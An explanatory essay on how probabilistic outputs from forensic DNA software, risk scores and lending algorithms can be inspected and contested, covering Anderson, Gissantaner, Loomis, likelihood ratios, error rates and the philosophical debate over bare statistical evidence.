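# Probabilistic AI outputs as evidence that can be inspected and contested

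## What does an adversarial reviewer need from a probabilistic output?

Courts, lenders and public agencies increasingly receive numerical conclusions from software. A DNA program may report how strongly a sample points to a suspect, and a scoring program may report how risky a defendant or borrower looks. These outputs are probabilistic, meaning they express degrees of support or expected frequencies, and a single case rarely proves them right or wrong. The institutions that receive them usually let somebody object. An adversarial reviewer is a person or body with reason and standing to find fault with an output, such as opposing counsel, a rejected applicant or a regulator's examiner. The party that offers the output is its proponent, and the party it is used against is its opponent.

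Three cases show how much these roles vary. The first is *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), decided by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. Police had found a gun in a bag with Anderson's ID. The gun carried DNA from several people, and the state laboratory could not determine whether Anderson was one of them. A private company then ran the data through its program TrueAllele and obtained a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one proposition is true, divided by its probability if a stated alternative is true. Prosecutors offered the number as evidence, and the defence asked the trial judge to exclude it. To admit it, the judge had to find that the method was reliable, and did. Anderson then pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether he possessed the gun.

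In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin reviewed the sentence of a man who had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a program that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The prosecution used the scores in its argument, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. Loomis could dispute the scores, but the developer kept the weighting of the factors secret. The judge had to choose a sentence based on accurate information and explain the choice, but did not have to find that Loomis would reoffend.

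The third case is a hypothetical but ordinary loan refusal from *Beyond Explanation* (2026). A lender's algorithm turns down an applicant, and the lender tells her that her credit history is insufficient and her debt is high relative to her income. The lender is both the proponent and the decision-maker. The applicant can complain and a regulator can examine the lender, but no neutral party has to make a finding before the refusal takes effect.

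### Inspecting, contesting and relying

Inspecting an output means seeing what it is based on, contesting it means bringing a challenge that could change the result, and relying on it means acting on it with good reason. Each can occur without the other two, so being able to inspect an output does not ensure that a reviewer can contest it or rely on it.

The loan applicant can inspect accurate reasons for the decision and still be unable to contest it, because she has no procedure for reopening it. *Beyond Explanation* faults the scholarship on algorithmic accountability for conflating inspection with contestation, and mentions six platform cases that failed on doctrinal grounds despite full algorithmic scrutiny. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats an explanation as only a basis for contesting a decision. Contesting it also requires background conditions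 such as legal guardrails.

Loomis was closer to the reverse position. He could not see how COMPAS turned his history into a score, but he could argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong. His expert told the court that it did not know which state's population COMPAS had compared him with. Anyone who uses a home pregnancy test relies on it without inspecting the chemistry or disputing the result, which is reasonable because other people have measured how often the test errs.

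Relying on a model can also be unjustified even after an opponent has inspected it in full. A party may build many models of similar accuracy and present the one that gives the answer it wants. The opponent learns nothing about the discarded models by inspecting that one. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) examines 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, plus 11 court rulings, and finds that they do not meaningfully address this kind of cherry-picking. The search for these rules used a language model, so it may have missed some.

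Contesting a decision also differs from what computer scientists call recourse. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), someone seeking recourse accepts the decision as correct and wants to reverse it, while someone contesting it thinks it is wrong. A rejected loan applicant who pays down her debts and applies again is using recourse. If the lender recorded somebody else's debts as hers, she needs to contest the rejection. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) lists several ways to contest a decision, including control over the input data, requests for revision and audits.

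The party challenging an output is usually at a disadvantage. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) describes defence lawyers in the United States who often cannot fully cross-examine the software used against their clients and have no technical standards for testing it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) points out that when the two sides' interests conflict, the party supplying an explanation has little incentive to make it revealing.

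### Admissibility, weight and proof

Admissibility is whether a court may hear a piece of evidence at all, and weight is how much the evidence counts once heard. For expert evidence in US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert* make the trial judge a gatekeeper. The judge looks at whether anyone can test the method and has done so, at peer review, error rates and controlling standards, and at acceptance among specialists. (How these rules treat a conclusion that comes from a machine is a harder matter.)

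In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a program called STRmix had produced a likelihood ratio of 49 million linking Gissantaner to a gun. The trial judge excluded it, largely over doubts about how the laboratory had tested the program on very small amounts of DNA. The Sixth Circuit reversed because it thought such doubts were for the jury to weigh. Admitting the ratio did not settle the case. The software attributed only 7 percent of the DNA to Gissantaner, or about eight or nine cells, and the court noted that these might have reached the gun through a handshake with his roommate, who owned the chest where police found the gun.

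Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test, but the Supreme Court of Wisconsin declined to consider the point because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. Instead, it limited the weight a judge may give the score. The score may not be the determinative factor, the judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence, and the report must carry written warnings about the tool. This protection is weaker than it sounds. The sentencing judge had told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as high risk, but later said that the sentence would have been the same without it, and an opponent has no obvious way to test that statement.

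A standard of proof sets how sure the decision-maker must be. Proof by a preponderance of the evidence means that a proposition is more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a distinctly higher standard, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which the prosecution needs for a conviction, is the highest. Courts generally do not attach a number to the higher two. Each standard applies to a particular question and a particular party. In Anderson's case, the government had to show by a preponderance that TrueAllele's method was reliable, which falls far short of proving beyond a reasonable doubt that he had the gun. In Wisconsin, a defendant who says a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

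A duty to give reasons differs from a duty to prove, under which a party loses if its evidence falls short. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule on credit refusals, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must disclose the principal reasons, which must be the factors it actually considered or scored. It need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without adding "too short", or "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how her car relates to repaying a loan. The lender must report its reasons accurately, but it does not have to prove that she would have defaulted or that the factors predict default.

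### From evidence to probability

A probability runs from 0 to 1. Odds express the same thing as a ratio, the probability that a proposition is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. The odds form makes it easy to update a belief on new evidence by Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. If the other evidence leaves odds of 1 to 10,000 that a suspect is the source of a trace, and a test gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000, multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 1,000 to 10,000, or 1 to 10. That is a probability of 1/11, about 9 percent. Counting the people who would fit gives the same answer. If the true source is among 10,000 other people, and the test always fits the source but also fits one other person in 1,000, about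 ten innocent people will fit as well, so the suspect is one of about eleven who fit.

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means odds of 1,000 to 1 that the suspect is the source only if the prior odds were even.

| Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 to 100 | 1,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
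| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) set out the same arithmetic in its 2016 report on forensic science and saw two difficulties with using it in court. People may hold very different prior odds, and many jurors may not understand how the prior changes the answer. Some commentators would therefore give jurors only the measured error rates and let them reason informally. For example, if two witnesses place the defendant 1,000 miles away, jurors could conclude that the match was probably false.

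An opponent also has to ask which alternative the ratio was calculated against. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, describes the alternative in Gissantaner's case as a mixture from three unknown and unrelated people, which leaves out the possibility that a relative of his contributed DNA. Forensic scientists and lawyers dispute how such ratios should be built and worded, but a ratio has no meaning until the party offering it states both of the propositions it compares.

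Risk scores raise the separate questions of whether they are calibrated and how well they tell cases apart. A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about 30 in 100 people given a 30 percent risk reoffend. A score can have either property without the other. If 30 percent of a group reoffend and a program assigns 30 percent to every member, it is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Another program might give 90 percent to everyone who will reoffend and 80 percent to everyone who will not, which separates the groups completely but badly overstates the risk. Wisconsin's opinion cites studies that put the predictive validity of COMPAS between 0.50 and 0.73. If these figures use the usual measure, they give the chance that a person who reoffended had a higher score than one who did not, with 0.50 no better than random guessing.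 They don't show whether the scores are calibrated.

The basic measures of a method that gives yes-or-no results are two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of true non-matches that the method wrongly declares matches, and the false negative rate is the share of true matches that it misses. A court cannot tell from these rates alone what share of declared matches are wrong, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of true matches among all the cases tested. For example, suppose a method catches 95 percent of true matches, has a false positive rate of 1 percent, and is applied to 100,000 people of whom 100 are true matches. It flags 95 of the 100 true matches and 999 of the other 99,900 people, so fewer than one in eleven of the people it flags are true matches. If half of those tested were true matches, about 99 percent of the flags would be right.

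An error rate also depends on which results are counted. PCAST imagines a method tested 1,000 times, with 990 inconclusive results, ten false positives and no correct answers. Its proponent could advertise an error rate of 1 percent by counting every test, but the rate is 100 percent among the conclusive results, which are the only ones anyone would bring to court.

### What a validation study can show

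Error rates have to come from a validation study, which tests the method on cases whose true answers are known, and not from casework. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified that the error rate was one in 11 million cases because only one mistake had been discovered, which assumes that every mistake is discovered. The bureau's own studies suggested a rate of roughly one in several hundred. PCAST wants test samples that resemble real casework, examiners who don't know the answers, researchers who fix their analysis in advance and have no stake in the outcome, and separate groups that repeat the work with open data.

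A method that makes no errors in a study may still have an error rate above zero. Under the rule of three, no errors in *n* independent trials gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/*n* on the error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A hundred trials without an error are compatible with a rate of 3 percent, and it takes 3,000 to bring the bound down to one in 1,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of zero complications, for samples above 30. With ten trials, the exact bound is 26 percent and the rule gives 30 percent. Drug safety specialists also use the rule under regulatory requirements, as *Exploring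 the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The bound means that a method with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of making no errors in the study. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 percent probability of lying below the bound, since that would require a prior.

The rule is a quick check on claims of very low error rates. In Anderson's case, the government's expert put the error rate for a ratio that large at about one in 146 trillion. Supporting that by counting would take roughly 438 trillion independent trials without an error, so the figure can only come from a statistical model and depends on that model's assumptions. The defence objected that it ignored operator mistakes and faults in the code. The Third Circuit called this speculation because the defence had tied no actual fault to the program. That is defensible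 as a ruling on admissibility, but the figure is not a credible estimate of how often such a conclusion is wrong. PCAST notes that where coincidental matches are very rare, human and technical failures dominate the false positive rate and may be hundreds of times more common.

Even a large, clean study covers only the kind of case it tested. Michigan's laboratory could answer the objection about Gissantaner's tiny sample because it had tested STRmix on mixtures with even smaller minor contributions. The minor contributor supplied 4 percent of the DNA in one mixture and 26 picograms in another, compared with 7 percent and 49 picograms in the case. Wisconsin had no equivalent answer for COMPAS in 2016 because, unlike New York, it had not yet validated the tool on its own population. A reviewer also needs records of the particular run. PCAST distinguishes a method's general validity from its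 validity as applied, and for the latter it asks for the procedures actually used, the results and the laboratory notes. TrueAllele's analysts choose how many contributors to assume, set parameters for degraded DNA and decide how many times to run the program. An opponent needs the records to check those choices, because an average error rate will not show whether they were sound in this case.

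## Can a high probability be enough to find against someone?

For about half a century, lawyers and philosophers have argued over cases in which finding against the defendant seems plainly wrong, even though the claim is more probable than the standard of proof seems to require. In these cases, the method used to calculate the probability is sound and the prior odds are fair, so an opponent can find nothing wrong with the number.

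### *Collins* and "Trial by Mathematics"

The modern debate began with a flawed probability presented at the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a robbery in Los Angeles in 1964. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), the prosecutor asked a college mathematician to assume a probability for each of six features: 1 in 10 for a black man with a beard, 1 in 4 for a man with a mustache, 1 in 3 for a white woman with blond hair, 1 in 10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car, and 1 in 10 for a yellow convertible. The product is 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted them.

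The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in *People v. Collins* (1968). Nobody had obtained the six probabilities by a reliable method, and multiplying them is only correct if the features are independent, but men with beards often have mustaches too. Even a correct product would have been the chance that a random couple fits the description, not the chance that the Collinses were innocent. If the prior odds of their guilt were 1 to 6 million, a likelihood ratio of 12 million would give posterior odds of 2 to 1, or about a 67 percent probability of guilt.

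In 1970 Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley published one of the first systematic accounts of how courts could use Bayes' theorem to evaluate evidence. Laurence Tribe attacked the idea a year later in "Trial by Mathematics". The critics who followed Tribe have argued that nobody can sensibly put a probability on a person's liability, and that doing so dehumanises the decision. But Tribe also remarked that all factual evidence is ultimately statistical, as the philosopher Martin Smith quotes him in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*

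### The bus, the gatecrashers and the prison yard

Tribe's article is also the source of the best-known puzzle. A bus runs down Mrs. Brown, who is color-blind, and nobody else sees it. The Blue Bus company owns 80 percent of the buses in town and Red Bus owns the rest, so it is 80 percent likely that a Blue Bus vehicle hit her. In L. Jonathan Cohen's version (1977), only 499 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo paid. There were no paper tickets, and no witness can say who paid. Any one spectator is 50.1 percent likely to be a gatecrasher. If that probability were enough to find against someone, the organisers could sue all 1,000 in turn and win every time, including against the 499 who paid. Charles Nesson's version (1979) is a criminal case. Ninety-nine of the 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard while one takes no part, and nothing shows which one. Each prisoner is 99 percent likely to be guilty.

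The bus puzzle is based on *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945), a Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court case. At about one in the morning, an oncoming bus forced Betty Smith's car into a parked one. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair." Rapid Transit had the sole franchise for a bus line on that street, and its timetable had a bus setting out at 12:45 on a thirty-minute run. The court ruled for the company because private and chartered buses could use the street too. It said that perhaps "the mathematical chances somewhat favor" Smith's claim, but that she needed evidence that would produce actual belief in it. The opinion gives no market share, and people added the percentages later to make the puzzle cleaner. The case itself may show only that Smith brought too little evidence.

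The argument for finding against these defendants has three premises:

- The statistics make the claim probable enough, meaning above 50 percent in a civil case and well above that in a criminal one.
- Evidence that makes a claim probable enough meets the standard of proof.
- A court should find against a defendant when the evidence meets the standard of proof.

Most theorists deny that a high probability is enough to meet the standard of proof, and they disagree about what else is needed. Others deny that the probability is so high, usually because evidence is missing. One can also accept that the probability is high and that it meets the standard, but give a policy reason for courts not to act on the evidence. A few writers accept the whole argument and think the defendants should lose.

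### Mock jurors

Misunderstanding the odds does not fully explain why people are reluctant to rely on bare statistics. *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) describes a 1992 experiment in which Gary Wells tested two kinds of evidence on mock jurors. One kind indicated an 80 percent chance that the defendant had committed the act. The other indicated that the defendant had committed it, and was 80 percent reliable. Jurors put the probability at about the same level in both conditions, but were less willing to find against the defendant when the evidence gave only a chance. Later experiments found the same result, and people show a similar reluctance outside the law.

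The two kinds of evidence are equivalent only if nothing else favors either company. If Blue Bus owned 20 percent of the buses, the prior odds would be 1 to 4. A witness who is right 80 percent of the time gives a likelihood ratio of 4, so her saying "blue" would only make the odds even. Because the experiments held the probability steady, they show that people want something besides probability. They don't show whether people are right to want it.

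### What a witness offers that a market share does not

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that the missing element is a causal connection between the evidence and the disputed fact. In her example, six of the ten cabs in town belong to Red Cab, and a cab of unknown color causes an accident. If a witness says that the cab looked red, the cab's color would explain why it looked that way. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain why one of its cabs caused the accident. The company's share of the cabs has no such connection to the accident. Thomson does accept some statistical evidence. If the racial makeup of a company's workforce differs widely from that of the local population, this suggests an intention to discriminate, which would explain both the statistics and the rejection of a particular applicant.

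Thomson thinks the causal connection matters because of what a person may invite others to rely on, not because it raises the probability. If Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery, Alfred can be 95 percent sure that Bert will lose, but he does not know it. If Alfred says that he knows, and Bert throws the tickets away, Bert has a complaint against him even if the tickets lose. A verdict also invites reliance, and according to MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes on the article, Thomson concludes that a correct verdict should not be correct by luck.

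False testimony is a problem for this account. Suppose a Red Bus vehicle hit Mrs. Brown and a witness lies, saying it was blue. A blue bus did not cause that testimony, but a court with no reason to doubt the witness can properly rely on it. Thomson's wording allows a reply, since she asks whether the alleged fact, if true, would explain the evidence.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, use a different test, called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. If the bus had been red, a decent witness would probably not have called it blue. But Blue Bus would still have owned 80 percent of the buses, so a court relying on that figure would still have found against it. Some probabilists draw a related contrast using likelihood ratios. They argue that the market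 share is the same whichever company's bus was involved, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it has no value as evidence. Christian Dahlman argues that the ratio is well above 1 under plausible assumptions.

Enoch and colleagues explain why bare statistics do not give knowledge, but they argue that the law should not care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask you to imagine choosing between two legal systems for your children. One convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge, and the other convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism.

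Enoch and colleagues argue that courts should distrust statistics because of their effect on incentives, adapting Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. Suppose 98 percent of a crowd are gatecrashers, and John knows that courts convict on that figure alone. He expects a conviction whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. The law can influence him only if it is true beforehand that he will escape punishment if he pays. The sensitivity condition is this same requirement viewed after the event. On this theory, courts can have reason not to act on statistical evidence even when it is as accurate as a witness. Enoch and colleagues admit that incentives are more complicated for a bus company, which decides on precautions and driving hours rather than on a single crime. Where the incentive problem is absent or other benefits outweigh it, they see no reason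 for the law to treat statistics with special suspicion.

Smith has a counterexample to the sensitivity condition. During a riot, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop and only one of them has paid. The police stop Joe, who is carrying one, and learn nothing else about him. Suppose Joe stole it on impulse when he saw the looting, and would otherwise have gone home without a television. Then the evidence is sensitive, because if he had not stolen he would not have been carrying one. It still seems wrong to convict him on it. The example also counts against the incentive argument, since convicting everyone who carries out a television would give Joe a good reason to leave without one. A practical objection is that a court would have to know whether Joe was guilty before it could apply the test, because the evidence is not sensitive if he is the customer who paid. Enoch and colleagues reply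 that testimony is sensitive at least in the best cases, but Smith thinks this reply needs more work. Michael Pardo prefers a related condition called safety, roughly that the belief could not easily have been wrong. *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (Enoch and Spectre, 2019) defends sensitivity against it.

### Errors that need explaining

Smith's own proposal is normic support. Evidence gives normic support to a claim if, given that evidence, it would take more explanation for the claim to be false than for it to be true. If a witness says the bus was blue and it was not, something must explain the false testimony, such as a lie, a hallucination or a misleading logo. If Blue Bus owns 90 percent of the buses and the bus turns out to be red, nothing needs explaining. A court can apply this test without first deciding whether the defendant is guilty, and it would not find against Joe, because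 he might simply be the one who paid.

The requirement is sensibly added to a probability threshold, because a witness's error may need explaining and still be quite likely, given how many things can distort a memory. But the theory lacks a reason why courts should care about the requirement. An innocent person suffers just as much from an error that nobody can explain, and Smith concedes that he has not yet given normic support the kind of justification that the incentive argument gives sensitivity.

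Sarah Moss argues that the standard of proof requires knowledge, but allows that a belief about a probability can be knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on this view a civil plaintiff wins if the court's evidence gives it at least 50 percent confidence in liability and that confidence amounts to knowledge. A conviction requires knowledge that guilt is extremely likely, or simply knowledge of guilt. Moss therefore has to explain what stops a well-founded probability from being knowledge. One answer is that the court has not ruled out a relevant alternative. Georgi Gardiner proposes that a standard of proof should directly require ruling out relevant alternatives, and notes that a possibility of error can be relevant without being probable.

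In the prison yard example, the obvious alternative to guilt is that the defendant is the prisoner who took no part, and the statistics do not exclude it. A witness who identifies a prisoner could also be mistaken, but a court does not normally have to exclude every way that could have happened. It is hard to say which alternatives a court must exclude without relying on either the probabilities or the verdict one already wants.

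### Comparing whole stories

Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen's relative plausibility theory replaces the threshold with a comparison, in which the version of events that best explains the evidence should win. In the bus case, an accident involving Blue Bus and one involving Red Bus explain the ownership figures equally well, so the plaintiff has not shown that her explanation is better.

Much of the theory's appeal comes from another puzzle, the conjunction problem. A plaintiff often has to prove several things, for example that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Suppose each has a probability of 0.7 and the two are independent. The probability of both is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and with three such elements it falls to about 0.34. A court that checks each element separately against a threshold of 0.5 would find for her, even though her whole case is more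 likely false than true. The problem shrinks if one element makes another more likely. If causation has a probability of 0.9 once carelessness is established, the probability of both is 0.63.

In research at the University of Chicago, Irvine found that most people average the strengths of the elements and fewer than 10 percent multiply them.

Comparing stories seems to solve the problem. Edward Cheng, who keeps the probabilities, compares the plaintiff's full story with each separate way in which it could fail:

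| Careless? | Caused the injury? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.49 |
| Yes | No | 0.21 |
| No | Yes | 0.21 |
| No | No | 0.09 |

If a court compares the plaintiff's story with each rival separately, she can win even when the rivals' probabilities add up to 0.51. The defendant would then be liable although one of the rival stories is probably true. Rafal Urbaniak raises this objection to Cheng. Pardo and Allen do not calculate probabilities in this way, but their theory risks the same result if the court compares one story for the plaintiff with several incompatible ones for the defence. Looking at the case as a whole removes the problem only if the court also asks whether the plaintiff's whole story is more likely than not.

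### The case for relying on probability

On the opposing view, a standard of proof is a way of managing mistakes. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict when the probability of guilt is above 0.9, the point at which convicting and acquitting have equal expected harm. If mistakes in either direction are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, the threshold is 0.5, which also gives the fewest expected mistakes. Over 100 accidents like Mrs. Brown's, a court that always finds against Blue Bus is wrong about 20 times, compared with about 80 times for a court that never does. Krauss (2022) argues that statistical evidence should be enough on its own in both civil and criminal trials. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) argue more modestly that the laws of probability keep fact-finding coherent and help courts avoid unjust contradictions,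 but do not claim that a Bayesian approach is sufficient or even necessary.

Finding against Blue Bus every time would minimize mistakes, but the company would pay for all 100 accidents after causing 80. Red Bus would pay for none and have little reason to drive carefully. Courts can sometimes avoid this by dividing liability among the companies. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), several companies had sold the drug that was later shown to have caused a plaintiff's cancer, but nobody could establish whose product was responsible, so the court assigned liability by market share.

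Anyone who thinks a high probability is enough has to explain why so many people disagree. Shaviro's *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* suggests that statistics may make the risk of error more obvious, not greater. A conviction based on an eyewitness also carries a risk, but nobody states it as a percentage. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wells's jurors saw an explicit 80 percent in both conditions.

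A more promising explanation is that people sense that evidence is missing. David Kaye argues that a court should be suspicious of a plaintiff who offers only a market share, and should lower its probability estimate accordingly. Dale Nance thinks defendants should win when evidence that one would reasonably expect is missing. This explanation fits *Smith v. Rapid Transit* well, since one might expect someone to have looked for the driver of the 12:45 bus. It does not fit the prison yard example, which stipulates that there is nothing more to find. In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, Schauer (2021) objects to such examples altogether, because a real prosecution starts with a specified act and the question is whether the defendant did it, while the prison yard and the rodeo leave the act vague.

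The probability itself may also be open to dispute, because it depends on which of a person's many groups, or reference classes, is used to calculate it. After Charles Shonubi was caught at a New York airport with 427.4 grams of heroin, prosecutors wanted his sentence to reflect seven earlier trips. Their expert used seizures from 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the airport to calculate that he was 99 percent likely to have carried at least 2,090 grams on those trips. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and that group is obviously less relevant, but other choices are harder. Another expert objected that the data might overrepresent experienced smugglers, who carry more, and the records did not show how many trips each person had made. Critics of the reference class objection point out that it also applies to witnesses, because their estimated reliability depends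 on which group of witnesses they are compared with.

### DNA cold hits

A cold hit is the nearest real equivalent to the prison yard. Police run DNA from a crime scene through a database and find a match to someone whom nothing else connects to the crime. Some American appellate courts have allowed convictions on such a match alone. In *Missouri v. Abdelmalik* (2008), the judge thought the evidence sufficient if the chance of another source was one in a quintillion and the location, quantity and type of the DNA were inconsistent with casual contact.

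The probability that the defendant is the source still depends on how many other people could be. If one unrelated person in 100 million shares the profile and there are 300 million other possible sources, the probability is about 25 percent before any other evidence. With 10 million other possible sources, it is about 91 percent. If only one unrelated person in a quintillion shares the profile, the chance of a coincidental match is practically zero. People who accept a high probability as enough can therefore reject weak cold hits and accept strong ones, but they must also be willing to convict a prisoner from a large enough yard.

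| Account | Premise it rejects | A strong cold hit with no other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson | High probability meets the standard | Passes: leaving the DNA would explain the match |
| Enoch and colleagues | Courts should always act on evidence that is probable enough | Passes: an innocent person would probably not have matched |
| Smith | High probability meets the standard | Fails: the match could be a coincidence |
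| Moss | High probability meets the standard | Depends on whether coincidence is a relevant alternative |
| Pardo and Allen | High probability meets the standard | Passes if guilt explains the match better than its rivals |
| Kaye and Nance | The probability is high enough | Depends on what a proper investigation should have found |

Enoch and colleagues add that criminals can rarely know in advance whether DNA at the scene will match theirs, so convicting on it does not weaken their incentive to obey the law. Smith accepts that his account conflicts with the cold-hit convictions and leaves open whether to revise the account or reject the convictions. His account looks weaker here than it does for lotteries. Some ticket has to win a lottery, so nobody needs to explain why a particular one did. But no innocent person has to match a crime scene sample, and if the chance of a coincidental match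 were one in a quintillion, most people would look for a laboratory error or an unknown twin before they accepted coincidence.

### Is a model's output a market share or a witness?

A model's output usually comes with a probability, but Smith argues that this doesn't make it bare statistics. An eyewitness's statement would still be testimony if an expert attached a measured reliability figure to it. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.* (1980), a Michigan court held Hertz responsible for a yellow truck bearing its logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90 percent of such trucks. Writers often cite this as a verdict based on pure statistics, but Smith disagrees, because a Hertz logo on somebody else's truck would need explaining.

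These arguments about trucks and witnesses also apply to software, where the important question is how the output relates to the fact in dispute. A program that interprets a DNA mixture analyzes a trace from the scene, and if the defendant contributed to that trace, that would explain the result. A risk score based on how often similar people reoffended is closer to a market share, since it would be the same whatever this person goes on to do. It also resembles character evidence, which Enoch and colleagues describe as perhaps a kind of statistical evidence about one person. Courts have traditionally excluded character evidence when deciding guilt but admitted it at sentencing.

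The line between statistical and individualized evidence is not sharp. Frederick Schauer and others have argued that all evidence puts people into classes, such as the class of people identified by a certain kind of witness. In Thomson's example, the drunken party counts as individualized evidence even though it happened before the accident. A risk factor that causes crime might similarly count as individualized evidence, but one that is only correlated with crime would not.

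Under Smith's test, an opponent can usefully ask the party offering a model's output what would have gone wrong if the result were wrong. The answer might be a corrupted sample, a mistaken record or a fault in the code, each of which somebody could look for. If the party can say only that the model is wrong in 5 percent of cases, the output gives the court little more than a market share statistic would.

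## What does a forensic likelihood ratio say, and what in it can be disputed?

With *E* for the evidence, *Hp* for the prosecution's proposition, *Hd* for the defence's and *I* for the background information, the formal definition of a forensic likelihood ratio is

LR = Pr(*E* | *Hp*, *I*) / Pr(*E* | *Hd*, *I*)

where the vertical bar means "given". A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution's proposition over the defence's, a ratio below 1 does the opposite, and a ratio of exactly 1 supports neither. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, explain the idea with two urns. Urn 1 holds 99 red balls and one green ball, and urn 2 holds 99 green and one red. Somebody draws a red ball without saying which urn it came from. The chance of drawing red is 99 percent with urn 1 and 1 percent with urn 2, so the ratio is 99 in favor of urn 1.

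There is nothing to dispute in the urn example because everyone knows what is in the urns. In casework, an expert has to estimate both probabilities and decide what to compare with what.

### The same evidence with different ratios

Suppose a burglar broke a window and police find a glass fragment on a suspect's jacket. The laboratory measures its refractive index, which is how strongly the glass bends light, and gets the same value as for the window. To keep the example simple, assume that glass from this window would always give that value, so the top of the ratio is 1. The bottom depends on where else the fragment might have come from. The shares in this table are invented:

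| Alternative to the broken window | Share of that glass with the same index | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A random window in the city | 1 in 50 | 50 |
| A random car window | 1 in 200 | 200 |
| Another pane in the same building | 1 in 2 | 2 |
| A random pane at the warehouse where the suspect works | 1 in 5 | 5 |

All four rows use the same measurements. Moving from city windows to car windows changes the reference population, the group the expert uses to judge how common the feature is. The third row has a different defence proposition, and the last adds background information about the suspect's job. An opponent who finds no fault in the laboratory's work can therefore still show that the expert used the wrong population, proposition or background information.

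Morrison (2017), in *A response to: "NIST experts urge caution in use of courtroom evidence presentation method"*, uses blond hair to make the same point, since it would be much stronger evidence in Beijing than in Stockholm. Morrison wants experts to tell the jury which population they used, so the jury can decide whether the choice was appropriate.

The two propositions usually exclude each other, but *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* notes that they may not cover every possibility. If they leave out a plausible explanation, the ratio can give only the odds between the two named propositions, not the probability that the prosecution is right.

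When the defence's proposition covers several scenarios, the denominator of the ratio is a weighted average of the probability of the evidence under each one. Each weight is the probability of that scenario if the prosecution is wrong. Suppose one unrelated person in a million shares a DNA profile, and a suspect's brother has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing it. If the only alternative source is an unrelated person, the ratio is a million. If a juror instead thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the brother left the DNA, assuming the suspect did not, the denominator becomes 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 0.000011, and the ratio falls to about 91,000.

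The 1 percent in the example is a prior judgment about the facts of the case, and it changes the ratio elevenfold. The roles of expert and jury are therefore not fully separate, although forensic scientists often say that the expert supplies the ratio and the jury supplies the prior odds.

### The transposed conditional

The best-known mistake with these numbers is to treat the probability of the evidence given a proposition as the probability of the proposition given the evidence. Lawyers call this transposing the conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose the person choosing between the urns picks urn 1 once in 100 times. The prior odds of urn 1 are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 99 gives even odds. The probability that the red ball came from urn 2 is therefore 50 percent, even though a ball drawn from urn 2 has only a 1 percent chance of being red.

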